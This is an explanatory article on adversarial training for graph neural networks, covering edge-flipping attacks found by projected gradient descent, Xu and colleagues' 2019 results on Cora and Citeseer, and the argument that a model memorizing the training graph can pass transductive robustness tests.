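# Adversarial training for graph neural networks and the problem of transductive evaluation

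## What is adversarial training on a graph?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. At each training step, a search procedure looks for small changes to the input that raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered input. Researchers developed the method mainly on images. On a graph, the input is a set of items and the connections between them, and an attacker alters it by adding or deleting connections.

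Social networks, online shops, financial transactions and the scientific literature form graphs, and some of these attract attackers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of such attacks, gives the examples of spammers who add false information to social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews.

### Classifying the nodes of a graph

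Most of this research studies node classification, which means predicting the classes of a graph's nodes when only a few are known. The usual test case is a citation graph, in which each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A paper's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it, and its class is its subject. Cora, the best-known example, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and seven subjects. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) treated citations as undirected edges. They gave their model the subjects of only 20 papers per class, about 5% of the graph, and tested it on 1,000 others.

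Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard graph neural network (GNN), a network that classifies a node from its own features and those of the nodes connected to it. It works by message passing. In each round, every paper collects the current descriptions of its neighbors, combines them with its own, and passes the result through a small learned transformation. For paper $i$, one round is

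$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that describes paper $i$ after $l$ rounds, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the paper's word features. The set $N(i)$ holds paper $i$ and its neighbors, and $d_i$ is the size of that set. $W^{(l)}$ is a table of weights that all papers share, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes only the weights, not the rule for averaging neighbors, so a GCN cannot directly learn to discount a particular neighbor. A GCN typically uses two rounds, so each prediction draws on papers up to two citations away.

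Without the sum over neighbors, a GCN is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper using only that paper's words. Kipf and Welling measured 81.5% accuracy on Cora for the GCN and 55.1% for the MLP. On Pubmed, a larger citation graph, the gap was much smaller, 79.0% against 71.4%. The edges help because papers tend to cite papers on the same subject. But an attacker can change the edges to mislead a GCN, while no edge change can affect an MLP. Using the edges is therefore justified only if a robust GNN is more accurate than an MLP under attack.

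### How one edge can change a prediction

In a hypothetical graph of four papers, A and B are about neural networks and cite each other, while C and D are about theory and cite each other. A trained model turns each paper's words into a single score, positive for neural networks and negative for theory. For simplicity, each round of message passing replaces a paper's score with the plain average of its own score and its neighbors' scores, with no nonlinear function. (Zügner and colleagues also drop the nonlinear function in the simplified GCN they use to compute attacks.) An attacker now adds one edge between A and C.

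| Paper | Score from its own words | Two rounds, original graph | Two rounds, edge A–C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| B | +2 | +1.5 | −0.25 |
| C | −9 | −7.5 | −4.7 |
| D | −6 | −7.5 | −6.1 |

In the first round, A's score becomes the average of +1, +2 and −9, which is −2, so the model now classifies A as a theory paper. In the second round, the model averages B's score with A's, and the result is also negative, although the attacker changed no edge at B. The exact GCN weights give slightly different numbers but the same signs.

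Real graphs show the same weakness. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks on Cora, each limited to one edge change per target. The attacks flipped the predictions for 26% to 32% of the target papers that a plain GCN had classified correctly. A naive baseline, which picks edges from node degrees and features without any optimization, flipped 13%. The targets were a deliberate mix of the best- and least-connected papers, those with the most and least confident predictions, and some random ones, so these rates are not estimates for the average paper. The attacks succeeded much less often on well-connected papers, as the formula would suggest, because one extra neighbor changes an average of fifty much less than an average of three.

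### Attacks, budgets and accuracy

An evasion attack changes the graph after training has fixed the model's weights. The edge between A and C was an example. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model trains on the altered version. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate how each change will affect training. Adversarial training on graphs aims to defend against evasion attacks.

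Both kinds of attack need a limit because otherwise the attacker could replace the whole graph. The edge budget is the number of edges the attacker may add or remove, and papers usually state it as a share $\varepsilon$ of the existing edges. With $\varepsilon$ = 10%, an attacker on Cora may make about 540 changes, wherever they do the most damage. A local budget also limits the number of changes at each node. Some attacks use the whole budget to get one chosen node misclassified, as in the Ngo experiment, while others try to lower accuracy across the entire test set.

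Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly on the unchanged graph. Robust accuracy is the same share on the attacked graph. It depends on the attack and its budget, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) explains that an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, because a better attack might do more harm.

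How tight the bound is depends largely on what the attacker knows. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes harmful edges against another model, usually a plain GCN, and applies them to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes them against the defended model itself, with full knowledge of its weights and the defense. Suppose a defense deletes every edge between two papers with few words in common. A transferred attack may use most of its budget on edges that this defense removes, while an adaptive attacker searches only among edges that will pass the filter.

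Ngo and colleagues consider it a strong and often unrealistic assumption that an attacker has full knowledge, and their attackers mostly train a substitute model from the data. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that transferred attacks matter in practice, since real attackers rarely know everything, but they treat adaptive attacks as the standard for judging a defense. They are right when the claim is about worst-case robustness, because surviving a transferred attack shows only that the defense stops the changes that happened to work on another model.

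### Transductive and inductive settings

Researchers can test a node classifier in two ways, which the four papers can illustrate. Suppose we know the subjects of B and C, and A is a test paper.

In the transductive setting, all four papers are in the graph during training. The model is given A's words and the citation between A and B, but not A's label. At test time, it predicts that label on the same graph. Kipf and Welling tested the GCN this way, and most familiar citation benchmarks come from this tradition.

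In the inductive setting, training uses only B, C and D. Paper A joins the graph at test time, with its words and its citation, and the model has to classify it. D can still serve as an unlabeled training paper, so an unlabeled paper is no longer necessarily a test paper. Bahi (2026) notes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that deployed systems work in this setting because new users, molecules and sensors keep arriving.

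The two settings also fit different attacks. Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion is unrealistic in the transductive setting because the test nodes take part in training, so the model should be retrained on the attacked data, which makes the attack poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise pair evasion with inductive learning and poisoning with transductive learning. Early work on adversarial training nevertheless combined evasion attacks with transductive tests. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, showed that a model can pass such a test by memorizing the training graph, and later work such as *EvA* (2025) tests on unseen nodes for that reason.

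### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the graph as it stands, where the loss is a number that grows as the predictions for labeled nodes get worse. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst graph an attacker could produce. Gosch and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\tilde{G} \in B(G)}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\, y_i\big).$$

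$G$ is the original graph, and $B(G)$ is the set of graphs that an attacker can reach from it within the budget. The network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts a class for each of the $m$ labeled nodes, and $\ell$ compares that prediction with the true label $y_i$. The inner maximum is the attack, which keeps the weights fixed and finds the allowed graph with the highest loss. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that graph. The two steps alternate because a graph that caused a high loss with the old weights may not do so with the new ones. Each search targets the current model, so every attack during training is adaptive.

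Four papers form six pairs, so a budget of one change allows seven graphs: the original and six with one pair altered. The inner search can try them all. If B and C are the labeled papers, the worst graph is the one with an added edge between B and C, which lowers B's score to −1.6. The outer step then changes the weights so that B scores positive even with this false neighbor, for instance by giving B's own words a stronger score or C's words a less extreme one.

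Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers. Changing two of these pairs can produce nearly seven trillion different graphs, and a 10% budget allows hundreds of changes. So the inner search on a real graph has to be approximate, and the quality of the training depends on how strong the attacks found by the search are.

### From images to graphs

The min-max formulation became standard through image classification. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let an attacker shift every pixel by a small amount, so the altered image still looks much like the original. If the loss stays low for every allowed change, no allowed change fools the network. But nobody could be sure of finding the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around a single image, and the searches ended in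 different places with nearly the same loss. This suggested that more searches of this type were unlikely to find a much more damaging change. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small photographs kept 46%.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied the formulation to graphs in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. They describe their method as the first optimization-based adversarial training for GNNs. The equation is almost the same as for images, but three of the conditions that made it work on images do not hold for graphs.

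A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. But a graph's edges are discrete. A citation, for example, is either present or absent, so the smallest possible change is adding or removing a whole edge. Xu and colleagues got around this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches over fractional edge changes and converts them to whole ones at the end.

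Nodes also depend on each other. An attacker who wants an image classifier to fail on one picture at test time has to alter that picture, but on a graph the attacker can alter something other than the target, as happened to paper B. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for another account that the fraudster doesn't control. In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say adversarial training is harder on graphs mainly because changes spread from node to node. For images, the search finds a separate worst case for each picture, whereas for a graph it must find one altered graph for all labeled nodes together, so a change that hurts one node uses up budget that could have hurt another. A prediction that rests on many nodes should be harder to overturn, so dependence could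 also help the defender, and it does for well-connected nodes.

The third difference is the most awkward because it concerns what the training should achieve. A person can confirm that an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can look at a graph with thousands of edges and confirm that each node still belongs to its old class. Zügner and colleagues tried to keep their changes unnoticeable by preserving the distribution of node degrees. This is a weak safeguard because, as Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, repeatedly swapping the endpoints of random pairs of edges can rewire a graph completely without changing its degree distribution. Most nodes in real graphs have few edges, so even a small budget can cut many of them off from all their original neighbors.

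To find out how often this matters, they generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, so they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after each attack. For most nodes, the commonly used budgets allowed many graphs in which the most likely class had changed. When the inner search returns such a graph, the outer step trains the model to keep giving an answer that is no longer the best one.

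## How are harmful edge changes found and used in training?

Training repeats the search for harmful edge changes before every update of the model's weights, so the search has to be quick. Xu and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which allows fractional edges during the search.

### Turning edges into adjustable numbers

A graph with $N$ nodes has $n = N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, or about 3.7 million for Cora. The method describes an attack by a vector $s$ with one entry per pair. An entry of 1 flips the pair, which adds the edge if it is missing and deletes it if it exists. An entry of 0 leaves the pair alone. Let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 if they do not. The attacked graph then has

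$$e'_{ij} = e_{ij} + (1 - 2e_{ij})\, s_{ij}.$$

The attacker looks for the vector that does the most damage while flipping at most $\Delta$ pairs:

$$\min_{s}\; \sum_{i} f_i(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k \le \Delta, \quad s_k \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the attack loss at node $i$, which falls as the model's prediction for that node gets worse, so minimizing it serves the same purpose as maximizing the training loss in the min-max formula.

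To obtain a gradient, Xu and colleagues relax the problem by letting every $s_k$ take any value in $[0,1]$. If a missing edge has an entry of 0.3, each of the two nodes receives the other's description with a weight of 0.3. The loss now varies smoothly with every entry, so one backward pass through the network gives its slope with respect to all of them.

Paper A in the four-paper example shows how the slopes guide the search. After one round of averaging, A's score is +1.5, the mean of its own +1 and B's +2. If A and C share an edge of strength $s$, the score becomes $(1 + 2 - 9s)/(2 + s)$, and its slope at $s = 0$ is −5.25. The same calculation gives the slopes for the other two changes an attacker could make at A.

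| Change at A | Slope at the start | Actual effect of the whole change | A's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A–C | −5.25 | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| Add A–D | −3.75 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Delete A–B | −0.25 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The slopes give the correct ranking of the three changes but the wrong size for each effect, because a slope is accurate only for tiny changes, and changing a whole edge is a large change. The method therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one.

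### Measuring the damage

The search also needs a definition of damage. Accuracy itself won't do, since it stays flat until a prediction flips and then jumps. Xu and colleagues tried two smooth substitutes. Both use $Z_{i,c}$, the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ for node $i$, and $y_i$, the node's label. The first is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, with its sign reversed:

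$$f_i^{\text{CE}} = \log Z_{i,y_i}.$$

The second adapts a loss that Carlini and Wagner designed for attacks on image classifiers:

$$f_i^{\text{CW}} = \max\Big\{ Z_{i,y_i} - \max_{c \ne y_i} Z_{i,c},\; -\kappa \Big\}.$$

The Carlini–Wagner loss measures how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes. It stops falling once another class leads by $\kappa$, so an attacker gains nothing by widening that node's gap further.

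Cross-entropy keeps rising after a node is misclassified, so an attack that maximizes it can waste edge changes on nodes the model already gets wrong. Suppose an attack halves the probability of the correct class from 0.6 to 0.3 for one paper and from 0.05 to 0.025 for another. The loss rises by 0.69 in both cases, although the model had already misclassified the second paper. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) found that when the budget is small compared with the graph, attacks using cross-entropy use much of it on such nodes. The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids this problem but does not favor nodes close to a tie, so in the worst case the attack makes confident predictions less confident without changing any of them.

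Their alternative, the tanh margin, applies an S-shaped function to the difference between the highest score among the wrong classes and the true class's score. The function is steepest when the two scores are equal, which directs the budget to predictions that a small change in scores can flip. They compared the losses on Cora ML, a citation graph closely related to Cora, where a plain GCN had 82.7% accuracy before the attack. With 5% of edges changed, the same PGD search lowered accuracy to 78.4% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 76.7% with cross-entropy and 72.6% with the tanh margin. The losses available in 2019 therefore missed a good deal of the damage possible with the same number of edge changes.

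### Taking a step and returning to the budget

Projected gradient descent alternates between a step that increases the damage and a correction that restores the budget. Step $t$ is

$$s^{(t)} = \Pi\big[\, s^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla f(s^{(t-1)}) \,\big],$$

where $f$ is the sum of the attack losses, $\nabla f$ holds its slopes for all pairs, and $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step. To attack a finished model, Xu and colleagues took 200 steps with $\eta_t = 200/\sqrt{t}$, which makes the hundredth step size a tenth of the first.

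The gradient step pays no attention to the limits. It can push entries below 0 or above 1, and it can push their sum above $\Delta$. The projection $\Pi$ takes the result, called $a$, and replaces it with the nearest vector that respects both limits:

$$\Pi(a) = \arg\min_{s}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (s_k - a_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k s_k \le \Delta,\; 0 \le s_k \le 1.$$

Sometimes it is enough to clip each entry, raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above 1 to 1. If the clipped entries still add up to more than $\Delta$, the solution puts a price $\mu$ on every unit of budget and minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (s_k - a_k)^2 + \mu(\sum_k s_k - \Delta)$. Each entry now has its own small problem. Setting the derivative $s_k - a_k + \mu$ to zero gives $s_k = a_k - \mu$, and clipping keeps the answer between 0 and 1:

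$$s_k = \text{clip}(a_k - \mu), \quad \text{with } \mu > 0 \text{ chosen so that } \sum_k s_k = \Delta.$$

So the projection subtracts the same amount from every entry before it clips.

A graph of three papers has three pairs. Suppose a gradient step produces $a = (0.9, 0.7, 0.4)$ and the budget is one change. All the entries lie between 0 and 1, but they add up to 2. If no entry reaches zero, subtracting $\mu$ from each one leaves a sum of $2 - 3\mu$, and setting this equal to 1 gives $\mu = 1/3$. The projected vector is about $(0.567, 0.367, 0.067)$. Halving every entry would also meet the budget, but the result, $(0.45, 0.35, 0.2)$, is farther from $a$.

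Subtracting the same amount from every entry can also reduce small ones to zero. If the third entry had been 0.1, the same calculation would have given $\mu = 0.233$ and a negative third entry. Clipping that entry to zero leaves the other two with a sum of 1.13, still over budget, so the shift has to grow to 0.3, which gives $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. Because the pairs share a fixed total, an entry stays above zero over many steps only if the gradient keeps raising it enough to offset the shift.

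The second calculation took two attempts because nobody knows in advance which entries will hit a limit. Trial and error would be impractical with millions of entries, but a bisection search can find the right shift because the sum of the clipped entries never rises as $\mu$ grows. The search starts with an interval that must contain the answer, from $\mu = \min(a) - 1$, where every entry is clipped to 1, to $\mu = \max(a)$, where every entry is clipped to 0. For $a = (0.9, 0.7, 0.4)$, the interval runs from −0.6 to 0.9. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the answer.

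| Trial value of $\mu$ | Sum after shifting and clipping | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.55, too high | 0.15 to 0.9 |
| 0.525 | 0.55, too low | 0.15 to 0.525 |
| 0.3375 | 0.9875, too low | 0.15 to 0.3375 |
| 0.24375 | 1.26875, too high | 0.24375 to 0.3375 |

Eleven trials narrow the interval to less than a thousandth. The number of trials depends on the width of the first interval and the precision required, and the number of pairs only affects how long each sum takes.

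### From fractions back to whole edges

The search produces a fraction for each pair of nodes, but an edge must be either present or absent. Xu and colleagues therefore treat each fraction as the probability of flipping that pair. They draw 20 random graphs using these probabilities, discard any that exceed the budget, and keep the one with the lowest attack loss.

With the probabilities $(0.567, 0.367, 0.067)$, a single draw flips only the first pair 33% of the time, only the second 15% of the time and only the third 2% of the time. It flips nothing 26% of the time, and in the remaining 24% of cases it flips two or more pairs and exceeds the budget. The projection guarantees only that the expected number of flips is within the budget, so the method has to check each draw. When the expected number of flips does not exceed a whole-number budget, each draw has at least a 50% chance of staying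 within it, so the chance that all 20 draws fail is less than one in a million.

Converting fractional edges to whole ones can lose some of the damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues count this relaxation gap among the main weaknesses of PGD on graphs. For example, half an edge between A and C gives paper A a first-round score of −0.6, so the model misclassifies A on the fractional graph. A draw gives either a whole edge and a score of −2, or no edge and a score of +1.5. If a second paper is in the same position as A, a budget of one change, split evenly, pushes both papers to the wrong side on the fractional graph, but one whole edge can flip only one of them. Drawing 20 graphs and keeping the most damaging one reduces this gap but does not eliminate it.

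The scheme has nevertheless remained in use. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) builds on an attack that also treats entries as flip probabilities and enforces the budget in expectation. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) uses a projected-gradient search to find the edge changes that most disturb a network's internal representations of nodes, without reference to any prediction task. Yang and colleagues still used PGD in 2025 to test robustness on Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon. The scheme's main practical drawback is memory use, because the search stores a number for every pair of nodes. Later attacks avoid this by examining only a sample of pairs at a time.

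### Alternating between attack and training

Each iteration of adversarial training takes 20 PGD steps on $s$, starting from the perturbation left by the previous iteration, and then one gradient step on the weights, with a step size of 0.01.

Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations and used the cross-entropy loss for both parts. They also doubled the network's hidden units from 16 to 32, following Mądry and colleagues, who had found that robust image classifiers need more capacity.

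Adversarial training needs about a hundred times as many passes through the network as ordinary training of the same network. Ordinary training takes about 200 iterations, each with one forward and backward pass. Adversarial training takes 1,000 iterations, each with 20 such passes for the attack and one for the weights, or 21,000 in all. This is practical on Cora because the network is tiny.

The training loop in Xu and colleagues' paper has no sampling step, so the weights are trained on a graph with fractional edges but tested on one with whole edges. Omitting sampling saves time and keeps training smooth, but because of the relaxation gap, the network learns to resist some graphs that no attacker could build.

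Gosch and colleagues later kept the alternation and the 20 attack steps, but they trained the network on the clean graph for the first ten iterations so that the first attacks would target a sensible model. They then computed a new attack in every iteration, using the tanh margin as both the attack loss and the training loss. They also attacked the validation nodes, a separate labeled set used to decide when to stop training, and kept the weights with the lowest loss under that attack. Choosing the weights by clean accuracy could favor a model that is accurate but fragile.

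Neither version is guaranteed to find the most harmful edge changes. As Xu and colleagues note, the loss is not convex in the edge changes, so the search may settle on a perturbation that is much less harmful than the worst one.

### How well the attack worked in 2019

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Cora and on Citeseer, another citation graph. The setting was transductive, so training used the words of every paper, including the test papers, but the labels of only 140 papers on Cora and 120 on Citeseer. Another 1,000 papers served as the test set. Xu and colleagues repeated each experiment on five splits into training and test papers and reported the average error, the share of test papers that the network misclassified.

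Their first experiment compared attacks on an ordinary GCN, all limited to changing 5% of the edges, or roughly 270 changes on Cora.

| Attack on an ordinary GCN | Error on Cora | Error on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner | 27.8% | 37.1% |

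DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, without using gradients. It raised the error on Cora by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for PGD with cross-entropy, so nearly all of the damage depends on which edges the attacker picks. Meta-Self looks weaker here partly because it was built for poisoning, and this experiment keeps the network's weights fixed. PGD also did more damage than the greedy attack, which is a fairer comparison because it is a version of Meta-Self without retraining.

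Xu and colleagues also built a poisoning attack by reversing the order of moves, so that the attacker chooses an altered graph and the network retrains in response. They proved that, if both sides play perfectly, an attacker who acts after the weights are fixed does at least as much damage as one who acts first. On Cora, however, the measured error was higher for the retrained network (30.8%) than for the fixed one (28.0%). They suggest that the retrained weights may have been poor, which would raise the error for reasons unrelated to the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that this alternating attack is weaker than running an ordinary evasion attack and training the network on the resulting graph.

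### How much adversarial training helped

For the main test of the defense, Xu and colleagues trained with a 5% budget and attacked with a 5% budget.

| Network and graph | Error on Cora | Error on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN, clean graph | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Adversarially trained GCN, clean graph | 18.1% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary GCN, attacked graph | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Adversarially trained GCN, attacked graph | 22.0% | 32.2% |

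On Cora, the attack added 9.8 points of error to the ordinary network and 3.9 to the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training removed about 60% of the damage. On Citeseer it removed about half. The clean error barely changed, which was encouraging because robust image classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy. The results varied by no more than 0.4 points across the splits, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

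It is less clear what made the network robust. The paper's code, *GCN ADV Train* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), starts adversarial training from labels that an ordinary network has already predicted, and Gosch and colleagues later attributed most of the robustness to these pseudo-labels. The test was also fairly easy, since it used the same search and loss as the training. Xu and colleagues reported that the trained network also resisted the Carlini–Wagner version of PGD and the greedy attack, but both of these use gradients too, and the tanh margin loss did not yet exist.

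Another experiment on Cora varied both the training budget and the attack budget. The next table gives the error rates in percent, with one row for each training budget and one column for each attack budget.

| Network | No attack | 5% attack | 10% attack | 15% attack | 20% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.1 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Trained at 5% | 18.2 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
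| Trained at 10% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| Trained at 15% | 20.2 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| Trained at 20% | 21.3 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

Under a 5% attack, the network trained at 5% made 5.9 points fewer errors than the ordinary network. Under a 10% attack, its error was 32.1%, compared with 32.7% without any defense. Xu and colleagues give no spread for these figures, so a gap that small could be noise. An attacker who knew the training budget could cancel the defense by using twice that budget. Networks trained with larger budgets lost their protection more gradually. The one trained at 10% still made 3.3 points fewer errors than the ordinary network under a 15% attack.

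Training with the largest budget is not a solution, because it raises the error on the clean graph, from 18.1% with ordinary training to 21.3% with training at 20%. It also helps little against weaker attacks. Under a 5% attack, the network trained at 20% had an error of 26.5%, compared with 27.9% for the ordinary network and 22.0% for the network trained at 5%. This is probably because the search uses as much of its budget as it can, so a network trained at 20% adapts to heavily altered graphs and rarely trains on lightly altered ones, even though the budget allows them.

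At each of the four attack budgets in the table, the network trained with that same budget has the lowest error. A defender seldom knows the attacker's budget, so the choice of training budget is a compromise. Xu and colleagues recommended 10%, which raised the clean error by 0.9 points and lowered the error under attack by 3.3 to 6.3 points, depending on the attack budget.

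## Why can a model that memorizes the graph pass a transductive test?

When Xu and colleagues tested their networks, the training graph had already included every test paper, with its words and citations. Only the edges that the attacker flipped changed between training and testing. Gosch and colleagues showed that a model can pass such a test by keeping a copy of the training graph and making its predictions from the copy, whatever graph it receives, which has little to do with resisting attacks. They list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used the transductive setting.

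### Errors with and without an attack

The argument compares two error counts. Suppose a graph has $N$ nodes and the first $m$ of them have labels. In the transductive setting, the remaining $N-m$ nodes are the test nodes. On the clean graph $G$, a model $f$ makes

$$L_{0/1}(f) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(G)_i \neq y_i\big]$$

errors, where the term in the sum is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Under the worst attack within the budget, it makes

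$$L_{\text{adv}}(f) = \max_{\tilde{G} \in B(G)} \sum_{i=m+1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde{G})_i \neq y_i\big].$$

Both formulas count errors on the same nodes, with the same words and the same true classes. Neither includes the ordinary growth of a graph, such as new papers and genuine new citations. Gosch and colleagues note that the attacked test is, strictly speaking, inductive, because the model classifies nodes in a graph it did not train on. But that graph differs from the training graph only by the attack, so a model can ignore every change without doing worse on the test.

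### A GNN with a stored graph

Their construction starts from any trained GNN $f_\theta$. It saves the clean graph and puts one extra step in front of the network. At test time, this step discards whatever graph arrives and passes the saved one to the network instead. The combined model, $\tilde{f}_\theta$, therefore gives the same predictions for every input:

$$\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{G}) = f_\theta(G) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{G} \in B(G).$$

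The extra step does not have to detect an attack, because it replaces clean graphs as well. Proposition 1 follows directly:

$$L_{0/1}(f_\theta) = L_{0/1}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta).$$

Storing the graph does not change the number of clean errors, and no attack can increase that number. The first equality holds because both models classify the clean graph identically. The second holds because the memorizing model's predictions never change, so the maximum in $L_{\text{adv}}$ is taken over identical numbers.

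In Xu and colleagues' experiment with varying budgets, an ordinary GCN with a stored graph would have beaten every defense they trained. It would have stayed at its clean error of 18.1% at every budget, without adversarial training. The best of those defenses had an error of 33.5% under a 20% attack.

Stronger attacks usually expose a defense that only looks robust, which is why Mujkanovic and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks. Even adaptive attacks can't expose the stored-graph model, because it really is robust in this test, in the sense that no edge change alters any prediction. An attacker with full knowledge of the model would find that the slope of the loss is zero for every edge. Some weak defenses also flatten the slopes, but a search that doesn't need slopes can break them. *EvA* describes one that evolves a population of candidate attacks and scores each by the accuracy that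 remains. Against the stored-graph model, every candidate would get the same score.

### Four papers and a lookup table

In the four-paper graph, B and C have labels, so A and D are the test papers. The correct score is positive for A and negative for D. The table gives A's score after two rounds of averaging in each of the seven graphs within a budget of one change.

| Graph at test time | A's score, plain model | A's score, stored graph |
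|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| A–C added | −1.7 | +1.5 |
| A–D added | −1.4 | +1.5 |
| B–C added | −0.25 | +1.5 |
| B–D added | +0.25 | +1.5 |
| A–B deleted | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| C–D deleted | +1.5 | +1.5 |

D's score is negative in all seven graphs, so the plain model makes no errors on the clean graph and one error under the worst attack. With the stored graph, the model makes no errors in either case.

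The model does not even need to store the edges. It can classify the four papers once, before any attack, and save the answers in a table:

| Words of the paper | Saved answer |
|---|---|
| A's words | Neural networks |
| B's words | Neural networks |
| C's words | Theory |
| D's words | Theory |

At test time, the model looks up a paper's words and returns the saved answer. An attacker who can change only edges leaves the words alone, so the lookup always succeeds. (If two papers had exactly the same words, the table could use the papers' numbers in the dataset instead.)

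An ordinary neural network can learn such a table. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, a paper on certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that no attack of a given size can change a prediction, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) observed that an MLP can usually reach high accuracy in a transductive test if it overfits to labels that a GNN predicted during training. The GNN uses the clean edges to predict the labels, and the MLP learns to reproduce them from each paper's words, without using the edges. An MLP that copied all the predictions of Kipf and Welling's GCN on Cora would match its 81.5% accuracy on the test papers, and no edge change could lower that figure. Scholten and colleagues therefore based their main evaluation on test nodes held out of the training graph.

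A defender can counter some attacks with just a list of the known nodes. In a 2020 contest at KDD, a data-mining conference, attackers added fake nodes to a large academic graph instead of changing the existing edges. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* that because the test nodes were available during training, defenders could memorize the genuine nodes and identify the injected ones. They could then delete every unfamiliar node before making any predictions. The researchers' own benchmark kept the validation and test nodes out of training, both for attacks that change edges and for attacks that inject nodes.

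### The memory also solves the min-max problem

Proposition 1 says that an attack does no harm to a stored-graph model, but the model could still be inaccurate. Proposition 2 compares it with the best that adversarial training could achieve. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights with the fewest clean errors, and assume that the attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so that $G \in B(G)$. Then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta) \le \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

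The right-hand side is the lowest worst-case error the plain GNN can achieve with any weights, which is what adversarial training aims for. According to the proposition, ordinary training does at least as well if it works perfectly and the model has a stored graph.

1. The unchanged graph is one of the attacker's options, so the worst option causes at least as many errors as the unchanged graph. For all weights, $L_{0/1}(f_\theta) \le L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$.
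2. An inequality that holds for all weights also holds between the two minimums, so $\min_\theta L_{0/1}(f_\theta) \le \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$.
3. By Proposition 1, $L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = L_{0/1}(f_\theta)$ for all weights. The weights $\theta^*$ minimize the right side, so they also minimize the left side, and $L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta L_{0/1}(f_\theta)$.
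4. Putting this value into the inequality from step 2 gives $L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}) \le \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$.

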